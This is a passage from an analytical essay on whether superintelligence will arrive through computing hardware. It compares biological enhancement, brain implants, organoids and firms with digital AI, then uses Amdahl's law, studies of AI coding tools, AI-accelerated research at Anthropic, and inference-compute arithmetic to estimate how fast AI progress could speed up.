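Biologists could select for a trait much faster if they did not have to wait for each generation to grow up. *Iterated embryo selection*, an encyclopaedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a procedure in which a laboratory would turn stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine them into embryos, and pick the embryos with the best scores. It would then take stem cells from those embryos and repeat the process. Many generations of selection would take a fraction of one childhood, and in theory a trait could rise by several standard deviations. Shulman and Bostrom put the gain from ten rounds, each choosing the best of ten embryos, at less than 130 IQ points.

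Genetic technologies are the only biological route that could plausibly reach superintelligence. *SRG 4*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, reports his view that these technologies might produce a population whose average member is more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived.

But an estimate of 130 points assumes that a linear trend continues far beyond the data. Researchers fitted the scores to data from ordinary people, who carry a mix of helpful and harmful variants. No known person has nearly all the helpful ones, so nobody knows whether the effects would still add up or whether such a person would be healthy. The Carmi Lab researchers point out that a genetic tendency towards higher IQ goes with a higher risk of anorexia and autism. Over ten rounds of selection, a side effect that was tiny after the first might become serious.

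The laboratory methods are also a long way off. Researchers have bred mice from eggs that began as skin cells. In September 2025, a team at Oregon Health & Science University reported a first step in humans. They put the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs and induced the eggs to discard half of their chromosomes, as natural eggs do. They fertilised 82 eggs made this way, and about 9 per cent developed for six days. The chromosomes had separated more or less at random, so the embryos were abnormal. Iterated selection would require this kind of process to produce healthy embryos many times in a row.

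Germline editing changes an embryo's DNA, so that every cell of the child, and later the child's own children, inherit the change. It doesn't require many embryos to choose from, but each change has very little effect. Lin and Plomin say that even the strongest common variants each account for less than 0.05 per cent of the variation in cognitive ability. For a variant with a frequency of one half, this comes to less than half an IQ point per copy. A gain of 100 points would therefore take more than 200 successful changes of that size. Editors would also need to know which variants cause the difference. A polygenic score can use a variant that is only near the causal one on the chromosome, but editing that variant would not change cognitive ability.

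In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first children with edited genomes, twins in whom he had tried to disable one gene to protect them from HIV. A court later sent him to prison for three years. In 2020, researchers at Columbia University found that cutting the DNA of human embryos with CRISPR, the usual editing tool, often made the embryos lose part or all of a chromosome. In May 2025, three international bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. Enhancement on the scale of a superintelligence would take hundreds of genetic changes, and people still dispute whether anyone should make even one.

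Good's loop could in principle run through people. A reader's comment on *SRG 4* replaces "machine" with "person" in his passage, so that an ultraintelligent person could produce even better people, who could do the same again. The argument is just as valid, but each generation would have to grow up before it could produce the next.

### Brain implants

A brain-computer interface records the electrical activity of neurons and translates it into commands for a machine. In the most precise versions, surgeons place electrodes in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The patient then tries to speak or move, and a program learns which patterns of activity go with which sounds or movements.

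Brain implants have produced remarkable results for people who can't speak. In 2023, Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford reported that a woman with a paralysing disease had communicated at 62 words a minute, compared with about 150 in ordinary conversation. With a large vocabulary, the program got about a quarter of her words wrong. In 2024, Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, reported 97.5 per cent accuracy with another patient, at about 32 words a minute.

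These speeds are low in computing terms. Claude Shannon estimated that written English carries about one bit of information per letter. At that rate, 62 words a minute is about 6 bits per second, and ordinary speech is about 15. Few people have such implants. Neuralink, the best-known company in the field, counted 21 people in its trials in January 2026, and university groups had implanted a few dozen more over the previous two decades.

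Better electrodes will raise these rates, but they may not make anyone much more intelligent, because the link may not be what limits people. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister argued in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) that people type, speak, play games and solve puzzles at around 10 bits per second, while their senses take in about a billion. If they are right, the brain already receives far more information than it can use, and sending it more would help little.

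The same summary of Bostrom's book gives similar reasons to doubt this route. Surgery is risky, eyes and ears already get information into the brain very well, and the brain probably has other bottlenecks. People also can't easily "download" knowledge from each other, because each brain represents concepts in its own way and an implant would have to translate between representations that no one can read.

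A better link would help with some tasks, since a person with instant access to a calculator and a perfect archive would make fewer mistakes and spend less time searching. Vinge agreed in 1998 that amplifying human intelligence might be slow to develop, but he thought it might be explosive once it happened. It's hard to see how it could be explosive if the brain still did all the thinking, because the brain's size and speed would stay the same. If the attached computer did a growing share of the thinking, the system would have a large computing component, and premise 1 would be true.

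### Neurons grown for computing

Living neurons outside a skull are the hardest case for the premise. They don't count as a computing component because they are biological, but a laboratory might be able to enlarge a culture of them by growing more.

Such cultures can do simple tasks. In the best-known experiment, published in *Neuron* in 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues at the company Cortical Labs grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a grid of electrodes and connected the grid to the video game *Pong*. Some electrodes signalled where the ball was, and activity in other regions moved the paddle. The neurons received a predictable signal when the paddle hit the ball and an unpredictable one when it missed. Within five minutes of play, their rallies became longer than those of control cultures that received no such feedback, though they were still short. Other scientists objected strongly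 when the team described the cells as sentient.

In 2023, Hongwei Cai and colleagues used a brain organoid, a small ball of human brain tissue grown from stem cells, to help recognise voices. They turned recordings of eight people pronouncing Japanese vowels into electrical pulses, fed these to the organoid, and had a computer program read its responses. After two days of training, the system identified the speaker 78 per cent of the time, up from about 51 per cent, though ordinary software does better. The improvement disappeared when a drug stopped the connections between neurons from changing, so the tissue itself seems to have learned.

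A culture of 800,000 neurons has about one hundred-thousandth as many as a human brain. Larger cultures are hard to grow because oxygen travels only a fraction of a millimetre through tissue without blood vessels, so the centre of a large organoid dies. Biologists are trying to grow working vessels, and they could also wire many small cultures together, but nobody knows how to copy what one culture has learned into another. Anyone adding a thousand cultures would have to grow them for weeks or months, train each one, and replace them when they died, whereas a trained program can run on a thousand more processors the next day.

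If biologists solved all of this, premise 1 could be false and the argument's conclusion still true. The first superintelligence would be made of living tissue, but it could enlarge itself by growing more. The hardware argument depends on whether the system can expand, and digital hardware is the clearest example of a system that can. On present evidence, though, neural tissue is much further from superintelligence than digital AI is, and it would expand more slowly.

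### Firms and markets

The rival with the best record so far may be the large organisation. Damien Sullivan argued in the 1998 debate, in a post included in Finney and colleagues, that superhuman intelligence had already arrived, because companies can produce things that no single person fully understands, such as a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. A chief executive's decisions rest on a superhuman amount of earlier work by other people. Sullivan credited language, writing, money and law, which let strangers cooperate in large groups and regroup when the task changes. Silicon Valley companies, for example, form, dissolve and recombine all the time.

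If Sullivan is right, premise 1 is already false, since most of these institutions are centuries older than the computer.

Whether he is right depends on what a superintelligence has to be able to do. Bostrom excluded companies because they are not intellects, but a definition that covers any system can exclude them only for lacking the required abilities, as they do on many tasks. An aircraft manufacturer is far better than any engineer at designing an airliner, a job that people can divide into thousands of parts, but it is no better than its best mathematician at having the one idea that a proof needs. *Superintelligence 5* calls a system of this kind a collective superintelligence and distinguishes it from a quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that no number of people could do in practice.

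In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, played a game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves over the internet with advice from several strong young players. The crowd played far better than most of its members could have alone, and Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game, but he still won. Adding another 50,000 average players would hardly have helped, because none of them would have seen further than the best players already on the team.

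People in larger groups also have to spend more time keeping each other informed. A group of 10 contains 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a group of 100 contains 4,950. Managers reduce the number by dividing the group into teams, but then information gets lost between teams and decisions wait for meetings. This makes organisations slow compared with their members. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, an employee of a shop chain can react to a thief at once, but the company's collective intelligence contributes only the procedures that somebody worked out months or years earlier.

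In the comments on the same summary, readers dispute how much the world gains from more scientists. One claims that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blames bad organisation. A physicist who works on graphene replies that the easy experiments are gone and each one he does is much harder than the last. The first reader's figures depend heavily on which advances count as significant, so the exact factor deserves little weight. Under either explanation, doubling the number of scientists would produce far fewer than twice as many important discoveries.

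A successful company can double its staff in a year, but mostly by hiring people who would otherwise have worked elsewhere. The world's supply of trained adults grows only as fast as people can raise and educate them. Sullivan did see a loop in technology, in which engineers use today's chips to design better ones, but he expected it to produce exponential growth and saw no reason to expect an explosion.

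So even if firms and markets count as superintelligent, their slow growth doesn't show that a computer-based system would grow slowly too, because copying a trained program takes minutes rather than the decades needed to train a new engineer. But in organisations that rely more and more on AI, most of the superintelligence would come from the AI, as another comment on *SRG 4* points out.

### The routes side by side

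The gains in the first, fourth and sixth rows below are what those methods would give if they stayed roughly as they are today. The other rows describe methods that don't work yet.

| Route | Gain from one round | Length of one round | Can the result enlarge itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | About 1 to 4 IQ points, less after losses in IVF | 20 years or more | No, only through its children |
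| Iterated selection | Perhaps several standard deviations after many rounds | Unknown laboratory time, then about 20 years | No, only through its children |
| Germline editing | Under half a point for a typical change | About 20 years | No, only through its children |
| Brain implant | Restores speech or movement, with no known gain in intelligence | Months for surgery and training | Only the attached computer can grow |
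| Lab-grown neurons | Far below human level so far | Weeks to months to grow a culture | Possibly, but each new culture needs training |
| Firms and markets | Large for work that people can divide, small for single insights | Months to years to hire and reorganise | Yes, up to the supply of trained people |

AI companies release new models every few months, so dozens of generations of AI could appear before one enhanced child grows up. For any of these other routes to reach superintelligence first, something would have to delay AI for a long time.

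### If AI is slow or forbidden

Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median chance of about 20 per cent that most of them would still not agree by 2100 that human-level AI existed. A delay that long could leave time for biological enhancement. If biologists made iterated selection work in people by 2045, the first children would begin serious research around 2070. They could then use the remaining thirty years of the century to improve the method for the next generation.

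A ban on advanced AI would give biology even more of an advantage. Training a leading AI model takes huge data centres, which inspectors can find, whereas selecting embryos takes a fertility clinic. A government that feared AI might also prefer to have more intelligent people. One reader of Bostrom's book proposed studying how efficiently money could speed up enhancement, because much more intelligent people might be able to reduce threats to humanity's survival. The same reader opposed taking that money from the little then spent on the risks of AI. (Another replied that smarter people would also have more dangerous ideas.)

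This is the strongest case against premise 1, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that even a brilliant person has only one lifetime to read and practise. Such a person might surpass any specialist in a field after studying it for a few years, but could not study every field. To far exceed the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, a society would need many improved people working together, and they would have the usual trouble coordinating.

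The other weakness is that improved people could work on AI. If AI is slow only because the problem is hard, the first generation with a gain of 30 or 40 points might well solve it before a second generation grew up. Biological enhancement would then have hastened computer-based superintelligence instead of replacing it. A ban on AI development would prevent this only if it lasted fifty years or more, while chips got cheaper and the people most able to evade it became more numerous.

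If there is no ban, someone who accepts the experts' 20 per cent, and gives biology an even chance of producing a superintelligence in a century without human-level AI, arrives at roughly 10 per cent. An even chance is generous, because nobody has yet taken the method through a single round with human cells.

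## How large the computing part has to be

In the routes most likely to reach superintelligence first, computers would do much of the thinking, but people might still do some of it. Premise 1 requires the computing part to be large, and the number of chips in a system is a poor measure of that. A genetics laboratory might own ten thousand processors and still spend nine-tenths of the time on every project growing cells and discussing the results. Replacing the processors with ones ten times as fast would shorten each project by only 9 per cent.

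A better measure is p, the fraction of a task's total time that the system spends on steps that more or faster hardware would shorten. The computing component is large if p is close to one. In the genetics laboratory, p is only 0.1.

An AI that works without people would have a p near one, though rarely exactly one. An AI that designs drugs, for example, still has to wait while patients take them. An AI that does AI research waits less, because most of its experiments also run on computers.

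For a person with a brain implant, p depends on how the thinking is divided between the person and the attached computer. If the computer works alone for an hour and the person then considers the result for a minute, p is about 0.98. If the person has to follow every step, p could be below a half, however powerful the computer is.

A company whose staff direct thousands of AI agents is harder to judge, because it uses so much computing. But if the agents finish a design in a morning and the managers take a week to approve it, p is small. Genetically enhanced scientists with ordinary computers are much like the genetics laboratory. They might be superintelligent, but more chips would hardly help them, so premise 1 would be false.

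### Amdahl's law

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued that extra processors would help less than people hoped, because some parts of a program have to run one step after another. The same arithmetic works for people and computers. Suppose that hardware makes the share p of the work k times faster, while the rest takes as long as before. The whole job then becomes faster by a factor of

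S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

The first term in the denominator is the time that people still need, and the second is what remains of the computing time.

| Share of work on hardware (p) | Hardware 10 times faster | Hardware 100 times faster | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Suppose a project takes 100 days, ten for work by people and 90 for computing. Processors ten times as fast cut the computing to nine days, so the project takes 19. The work by people is now more than half of the total, and another tenfold improvement in the processors saves only about eight days. Even this small share of human work therefore keeps the overall speedup below tenfold, however much hardware the company buys.

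The formula implies that a system can become G times faster through hardware alone only if p, the computing share, is greater than 1 − 1/G. That is more than half for a doubling and more than 90 per cent for a tenfold gain. Ten years of work could fit into a hard takeoff of 300 hours only if people accounted for at most about 0.3 per cent of that work.

Amdahl's law describes a fixed piece of work, but people with faster machines often do different work, such as running a hundred experiments where they would once have chosen one. A reader of the Redwood Research blog on AI safety objected to measuring progress by the "fraction of work done by AIs" because having AIs changes what a company does. The law also concerns only speed, but a system might use extra hardware to do better work in the same time.

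### Programmers with AI tools

Nobody can measure p for a superintelligence, but economists and computer scientists have measured what happens when programmers hand much of their work to AI. Programmers save a set of related changes to a program as a commit. They then open a pull request to ask colleagues to review changes and add them to the main version. Finally, they make the finished version available to users as a release.

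In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Among those active for at least three months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

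AI probably did not cause all of that increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer first used the tools and kept rising with further use. The company did not assign the tools at random, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

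By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as written by AI. If AI had taken over 90 per cent of the working time and done its part almost instantly, output could have risen tenfold. But the label records who wrote the code, and developers also spend time deciding what to build and checking the result. An earlier guess, in a Redwood Research post, was that even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code.

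The company's spending also rose much faster than its output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, its main AI tool, rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. Some of the extra spending replaced spending on an older tool, so the comparison is not exact.

Code review became the bottleneck. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company responded by automating much of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which is some evidence that quality held up, though He and colleagues could not measure every kind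 of defect.

A much larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), found a sharper drop between writing code and finishing a product. It covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Many developers who appeared not to use AI might have been using it privately, so the study matched each new user of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

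Developers who adopted every generation of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Their commits rose by 180 per cent and the number of projects they worked on by 50 per cent, but their releases rose by only 30 per cent. The figure for releases may be too low. As Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*, the researchers did not estimate the effect of autonomous agents on releases, because the agents cannot release software directly. However, a release is useful only if somebody wants it. Developers have put more new apps on the major marketplaces since mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen.

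Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. At zero, more of one input cannot make up for a shortage of the other at all. At any value below one, even an unlimited supply of one input raises output by only a limited amount. They estimate a value of 0.25 for AI output and human effort. If 1 per cent more code initially yields 0.9 per cent more output at the next stage, their formula implies that unlimited code would only slightly more than double that output.

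This limit is stricter than the one Amdahl's law gives, because the formula holds the human effort at the later stage fixed. But programmers who no longer write code could review and test it instead, so the gain should grow as companies reorganise.

It is becoming harder to measure by experiment how much AI speeds people up. In a trial by METR in early 2025, experienced developers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools. METR (2026) concluded that the data from a newer experiment were unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Their absence probably makes the measured benefit too small. METR thinks the tools had probably become more helpful by early 2026.

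### Research inside AI companies

AI companies are the best place to look for a high p, because they have the most capable agents and their research is done largely on computers. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Staff had divided the work into 378 kinds of task and weighted each by the time people spent on it. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, which is a possible source of bias.

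If p were 0.26, even unlimited hardware would make the research only 1.35 times faster. But p differs from the share of work that Claude leads. AI also speeds up tasks that people lead, which raises p, and people still supervise the tasks that Claude leads, which lowers it.

In OpenAI's figures from the same month, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene, according to Help Net Security. How much this lowers p depends on how long the agent has to wait. If an agent works for six hours and somebody answers its question in ten minutes, p is about 0.97. If it asks in the evening and nobody answers for 16 hours, p falls to 0.27.

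METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a later and more independent source. A small team spent eleven weeks examining internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of it to the use of AI.

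The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions by saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

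Anthropic's employees reported far larger gains. In February, the median researcher claimed to be twice as productive with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, users of the best internal model said they were around 12 times as productive. These figures came from informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat program, and METR considered them very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). People may misjudge their own speed, and a gain for one employee is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

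Amdahl's law shows how the employees could still be partly right. If their gains are real but apply to only half of the research, a twofold gain on that half makes the whole 1.33 times faster. A twelvefold gain makes it 1.85 times faster, which is close to METR's estimate. This is only an illustration, because a company's rate of progress also depends on other factors, such as how hard the remaining problems are.

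The law also implies that AI can double the speed of research while people still do nearly half of the work. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before full automation. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own safety threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

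### When the human share shrinks

The ceilings in Amdahl's law are permanent only if p stays fixed, and there is good evidence that p changes. When people could not review code fast enough, the software company gave much of the reviewing to AI. Anthropic's estimate of the share of work that Claude leads rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months.

People might still choose to keep part of the work for themselves. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Anthropic also wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. If a developer had to use each new model to build the next, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, however fast its computers were, and a 90-day wait would allow four. But an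 older model could keep working during the wait, so the real limit would be looser.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a mathematical model of AI research in which the human share shrinks as AI improves. The model divides research into many tasks, all of which people can do and a fraction α of which AI can do. The tasks are complements, so even a lot of work on one only partly makes up for too little on another. Tadepalli's central value for σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.61.

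AI progress helps the research in two ways:

- Capability increases, so AI can do more of the tasks. When the general level of AI technology rises by 1 per cent, the share that only people can do shrinks by μ per cent. This is the capability elasticity.
- Efficiency increases, so each unit of inference compute does more research on the tasks that AI can already do. When the level of technology rises by 1 per cent, this output rises by η per cent. This is the efficiency elasticity. (It differs from algorithmic efficiency, which concerns training.)

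With unlimited AI labour, the most research that the company could do, compared with its staff alone, would be

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

If σ is zero, this is the same ceiling as in Amdahl's law, so AI that can do 90 per cent of the tasks raises output at most tenfold. The ceiling would be about 22-fold at Demirer and colleagues' elasticity of 0.25, and about 370-fold at Tadepalli's 0.61. The ceiling set by the few tasks left to humans therefore depends heavily on how far good work on one task can make up for slow work on another, which nobody has measured well for AI research.

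AI labour also isn't unlimited in practice. Tadepalli's formula for total output gives these results, as multiples of what the staff could do alone:

| Tasks AI can do | AI labour equal to 10 times the staff | AI labour equal to 100 times the staff |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 |

If AI can do only half of the tasks, ten times as much AI labour adds little, because the work still has to wait for people to do the other half. Extending AI to 90 per cent of the tasks helps much more. But with AI labour worth ten times the staff, going beyond about 91 per cent brings no further gain, because the same AI labour has to cover more tasks. The company then needs more AI labour, which in the model comes from greater efficiency.

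For AI progress to keep speeding up with a fixed number of chips and researchers, both elasticities have to be high enough:

λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β

Here β measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find as the technology advances, and λ is less than one if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts. In the long run, the weaker of the two conditions determines the outcome. Capability matters more if AI labour is plentiful but some tasks still need people, while efficiency matters more if AI can do nearly everything but AI labour is scarce.

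Tadepalli thinks efficiency is the more likely bottleneck. He expresses each condition as a return on research effort that has to exceed one. For efficiency, he divides its yearly growth (0.92 on a logarithmic scale) by the growth of research staff (0.86) and gets 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's time horizons and gets 3.45. He estimates, from how working hours divide between short and long tasks, that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. Even if σ were zero, as in Amdahl's law, his formula would give a capability return of about 1.35, still above the efficiency return.

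Both figures are very uncertain. When Tadepalli varied the inputs over the ranges in the published evidence, both conditions held in 49 per cent of the simulations. He says this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) used a different model and estimated that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

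The capability estimate is probably the less reliable of the two, despite its comfortable margin, because Tadepalli assumes that the length of a task determines whether AI can do it. Choosing which experiment to run may take an expert ten minutes and still be harder for an AI than a week of programming. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested seemed to have this weakness. If this kind of judgement is slow to automate, people could remain the bottleneck long after AI can complete month-long programming projects.

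The model also leaves out experimental compute, so it can't show whether AI researchers would run short of machines to test their ideas. It holds the number of chips fixed, which is a harder test than the hardware argument requires. In Tadepalli's formula, doubling the number of chips adds as much AI labour as doubling efficiency, so a company that can keep buying chips depends less on making each one do more.

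## What more hardware adds to a machine's ability

Buying chips helps only if a machine can turn them into faster or better thinking, as premise 2 claims. Nobody can improve a brain by adding hardware in this way. An adult skull has no room for more tissue, and the brain already uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. Most neurons fire no more than about 200 times a second, and even the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at only about 120 metres per second. A bigger brain would need longer fibres, so signals would take longer to cross it. Thicker fibres would carry signals faster, but they would fill up the extra space. There is also no way to copy what one brain has learned into another.

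A computer can fill a building, draw as much electricity as its owners can supply, and receive a copy of a finished program in minutes. Its parts are also far faster than neurons, but it's easy to misjudge how much this speed helps.

### Brains and chips compared

The factor of ten million in Bostrom's book compares the speed of a computer's components with that of neurons. A mind on a computer would not necessarily think ten million times faster than a person, because a machine may need very many operations to do the work of one neuron.

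*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on AI, tries to allow for this. If neurons fire 100 times a second and imitating each firing takes 1,000 sequential transistor operations, a machine running at a billion operations a second would still think 10,000 times as fast as a person. The estimate leaves out the work of deciding whether a neuron should fire, though the page gives reasons to doubt that this would take many more than a thousand sequential steps.

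The calculation counts only the steps that must happen one after another, and assumes there are enough transistors to imitate every neuron at once. At 200 transistors per neuron, 86 billion neurons would take about 17 trillion transistors, or about 80 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, not counting any transistors for the 100 trillion synapses. Nobody knows how to design such a machine. An ordinary chip must process the neurons in batches, so its speed depends on the total amount of computation.

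Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts about that total for Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). His main method was to count the signals that pass through synapses, perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ a second, and allow 1 to 100 FLOP for each, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Bostrom counted more signals because he assumed that an average neuron fires 100 times a second, while Carlsmith assumed once a second or less. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software, and saw a less than 10 per cent chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹.

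The upper figure comes partly from physics. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. If each FLOP corresponds to at least one erasure, the brain can't be doing many more FLOPs a second than that.

The next table compares these estimates with a chip that delivers 3 × 10¹⁴ usable FLOP/s, which is about what a recent AI chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s delivers at 30 per cent utilisation.

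| FLOP/s needed to match a brain | Chips needed to think at human speed |
|---|---|
| 10¹³ | One chip could run 30 such minds |
| 10¹⁵ | About 3 |
| 10¹⁷ | About 330 |
| 10²¹ | About 3.3 million |

So a chip whose parts are ten million times as fast as neurons might still think 330 times more slowly than a person. An old forum post, *The first AI probably won’t be very smart*, cites a computer that took 40 minutes to simulate one second of brain activity. This was Japan's K computer, which in 2013 simulated a network with only about 2 per cent as many neurons as a human brain. The simulation also imitated biology in more detail than thinking probably requires, so it is better evidence of the computing power needed to simulate neurons than of the computing power needed for intelligence.

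Experts have disagreed this widely for a long time. Vinge described a 1992 workshop where some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others thought that single neurons might do much more than most people believed, in which case computers could fall short by a factor of as much as ten billion. The fastest computers then ran at roughly 10¹¹ FLOP/s, so these estimates for the brain ranged from about 10¹⁴ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is almost the same range.

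These estimates don't establish which real machine would be enough. Carlsmith assumed that the machine had enough memory and could move data as fast as its processors used it, but in practice memory and data transfer often slow an AI system down. Training a program also takes much more calculation than running it. But developers can use that calculation in place of knowledge, since training can produce software that nobody knows how to write by hand.

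### Running faster

Operators can use extra hardware to run the same model faster, but only up to a limit. Clock speeds have stayed at a few billion cycles a second since about 2005, because faster switching would produce more heat than a chip can get rid of. Any speedup from extra chips therefore has to come from dividing the work among them.

A language model produces text one token (about three-quarters of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it passes numbers through a series of layers, and each layer needs the result of the one before. Several chips can share the work within a layer, but they have to exchange their results before the next layer can start. If a model has 100 layers, with two exchanges per layer that take five microseconds each, the exchanges alone take a millisecond per token, so the model can't produce more than 1,000 tokens a second, however many chips it runs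 on.

Special hardware can run a large model at nearly a thousand tokens a second. In November 2024, the chip company Cerebras reported 969 tokens a second for a model with 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It used chips the size of a dinner plate, which avoid most of the delay between separate chips. That speed is about 300 times as fast as ordinary speech. It is far short of ten million times, but a system that could do ten months of reasoning in a day would still be very useful.

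### Running more copies

Once developers have trained a model, its operators can run as many copies as their hardware allows. For each token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition with every parameter that it uses. The number of streams of text that a machine can produce at once is therefore

streams = usable FLOP/s ÷ (2 × active parameters × tokens per second)

The formula counts active parameters because many models use only some of their parameters for any one token. They consist largely of many smaller networks, called experts, and pick a few of them each time. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, is one of these. Gerke, in *Mistral stellt sein bislang größtes KI-Modell vor*, gives about 49 billion active parameters for the preview version. At 50 tokens a second, on the same chip as before, this comes to

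3 × 10¹⁴ ÷ (2 × 4.9 × 10¹⁰ × 50) ≈ 61

Mistral (2026) gives 52 billion active parameters for the version released in November, which lowers the result to 58. So one chip could produce about 60 streams, each about 15 times as fast as a person speaks, and a hundred thousand chips could produce about six million streams.

The formula ignores memory, though. Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters in total, which take up 1.05 terabytes at one byte each. A Blackwell chip has about 0.19 terabytes of memory, so the model needs at least six chips to run. Eight chips leave some memory to spare, and the formula gives about 480 streams for all eight together.

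The chips also have to read the parameters from memory for every new token. If each stream did this separately, it would read 49 gigabytes fifty times a second, or about 2.5 terabytes a second. A Blackwell chip can read about 8 terabytes a second, enough for three streams, but each chip has to run sixty. Operators avoid most of this reading by advancing many streams together, so that each read serves all of them. With 480 streams, nearly every expert will be in use at each step, so the group has to read the whole model fifty times a second. That takes about 53 terabytes a second, close to the limit of 64 for the eight chips.

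Attention takes up the rest of the memory. To process each new token, the model uses a stored record of all the earlier ones, and both the record and the work of using it grow with the length of the text. Suppose the record takes 100 kilobytes per token, a plausible figure for an efficient design. A text of 10,000 tokens then needs one gigabyte, and the space left on the eight chips is enough for about 480 streams. At 100,000 tokens, it is enough for only 48, or six per chip. Mistral Large 4 accepts up to a million tokens, and at that length all eight chips could run only four streams between them.

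The copies are cheap to run. Mistral charges $2.10 per million tokens of output, so an hour of output from one copy costs about 38 cents, plus the charge for input. How much the copies can do together depends on the work, because they all learned the same things in training and tend to make the same mistakes.

### Thinking for longer

Operators can use more computing on each problem instead of running more copies. Since late 2024, AI companies have sold "reasoning" models, which write out many intermediate steps before giving an answer. Each additional step uses more inference compute. Developers train these models by rewarding correct final answers, and the models learn habits such as checking a result or starting again.

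Models usually do better when they think for longer, but each further gain takes much more computing than the last. In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 on its first set of puzzles. The model solved 75.7 per cent with a modest amount of computing and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much. In 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues kept a smaller model thinking by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 50 to 57 per cent and then levelled off.

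The philosopher Toby Ord compared two uses of compute, based on OpenAI's charts for the same kind of competition. Using a hundred times as much compute for each answer raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent. Using a hundred times as much for the reinforcement learning that produces a reasoning model raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. But training happens once and improves every later answer, while longer thinking requires extra compute for each question.

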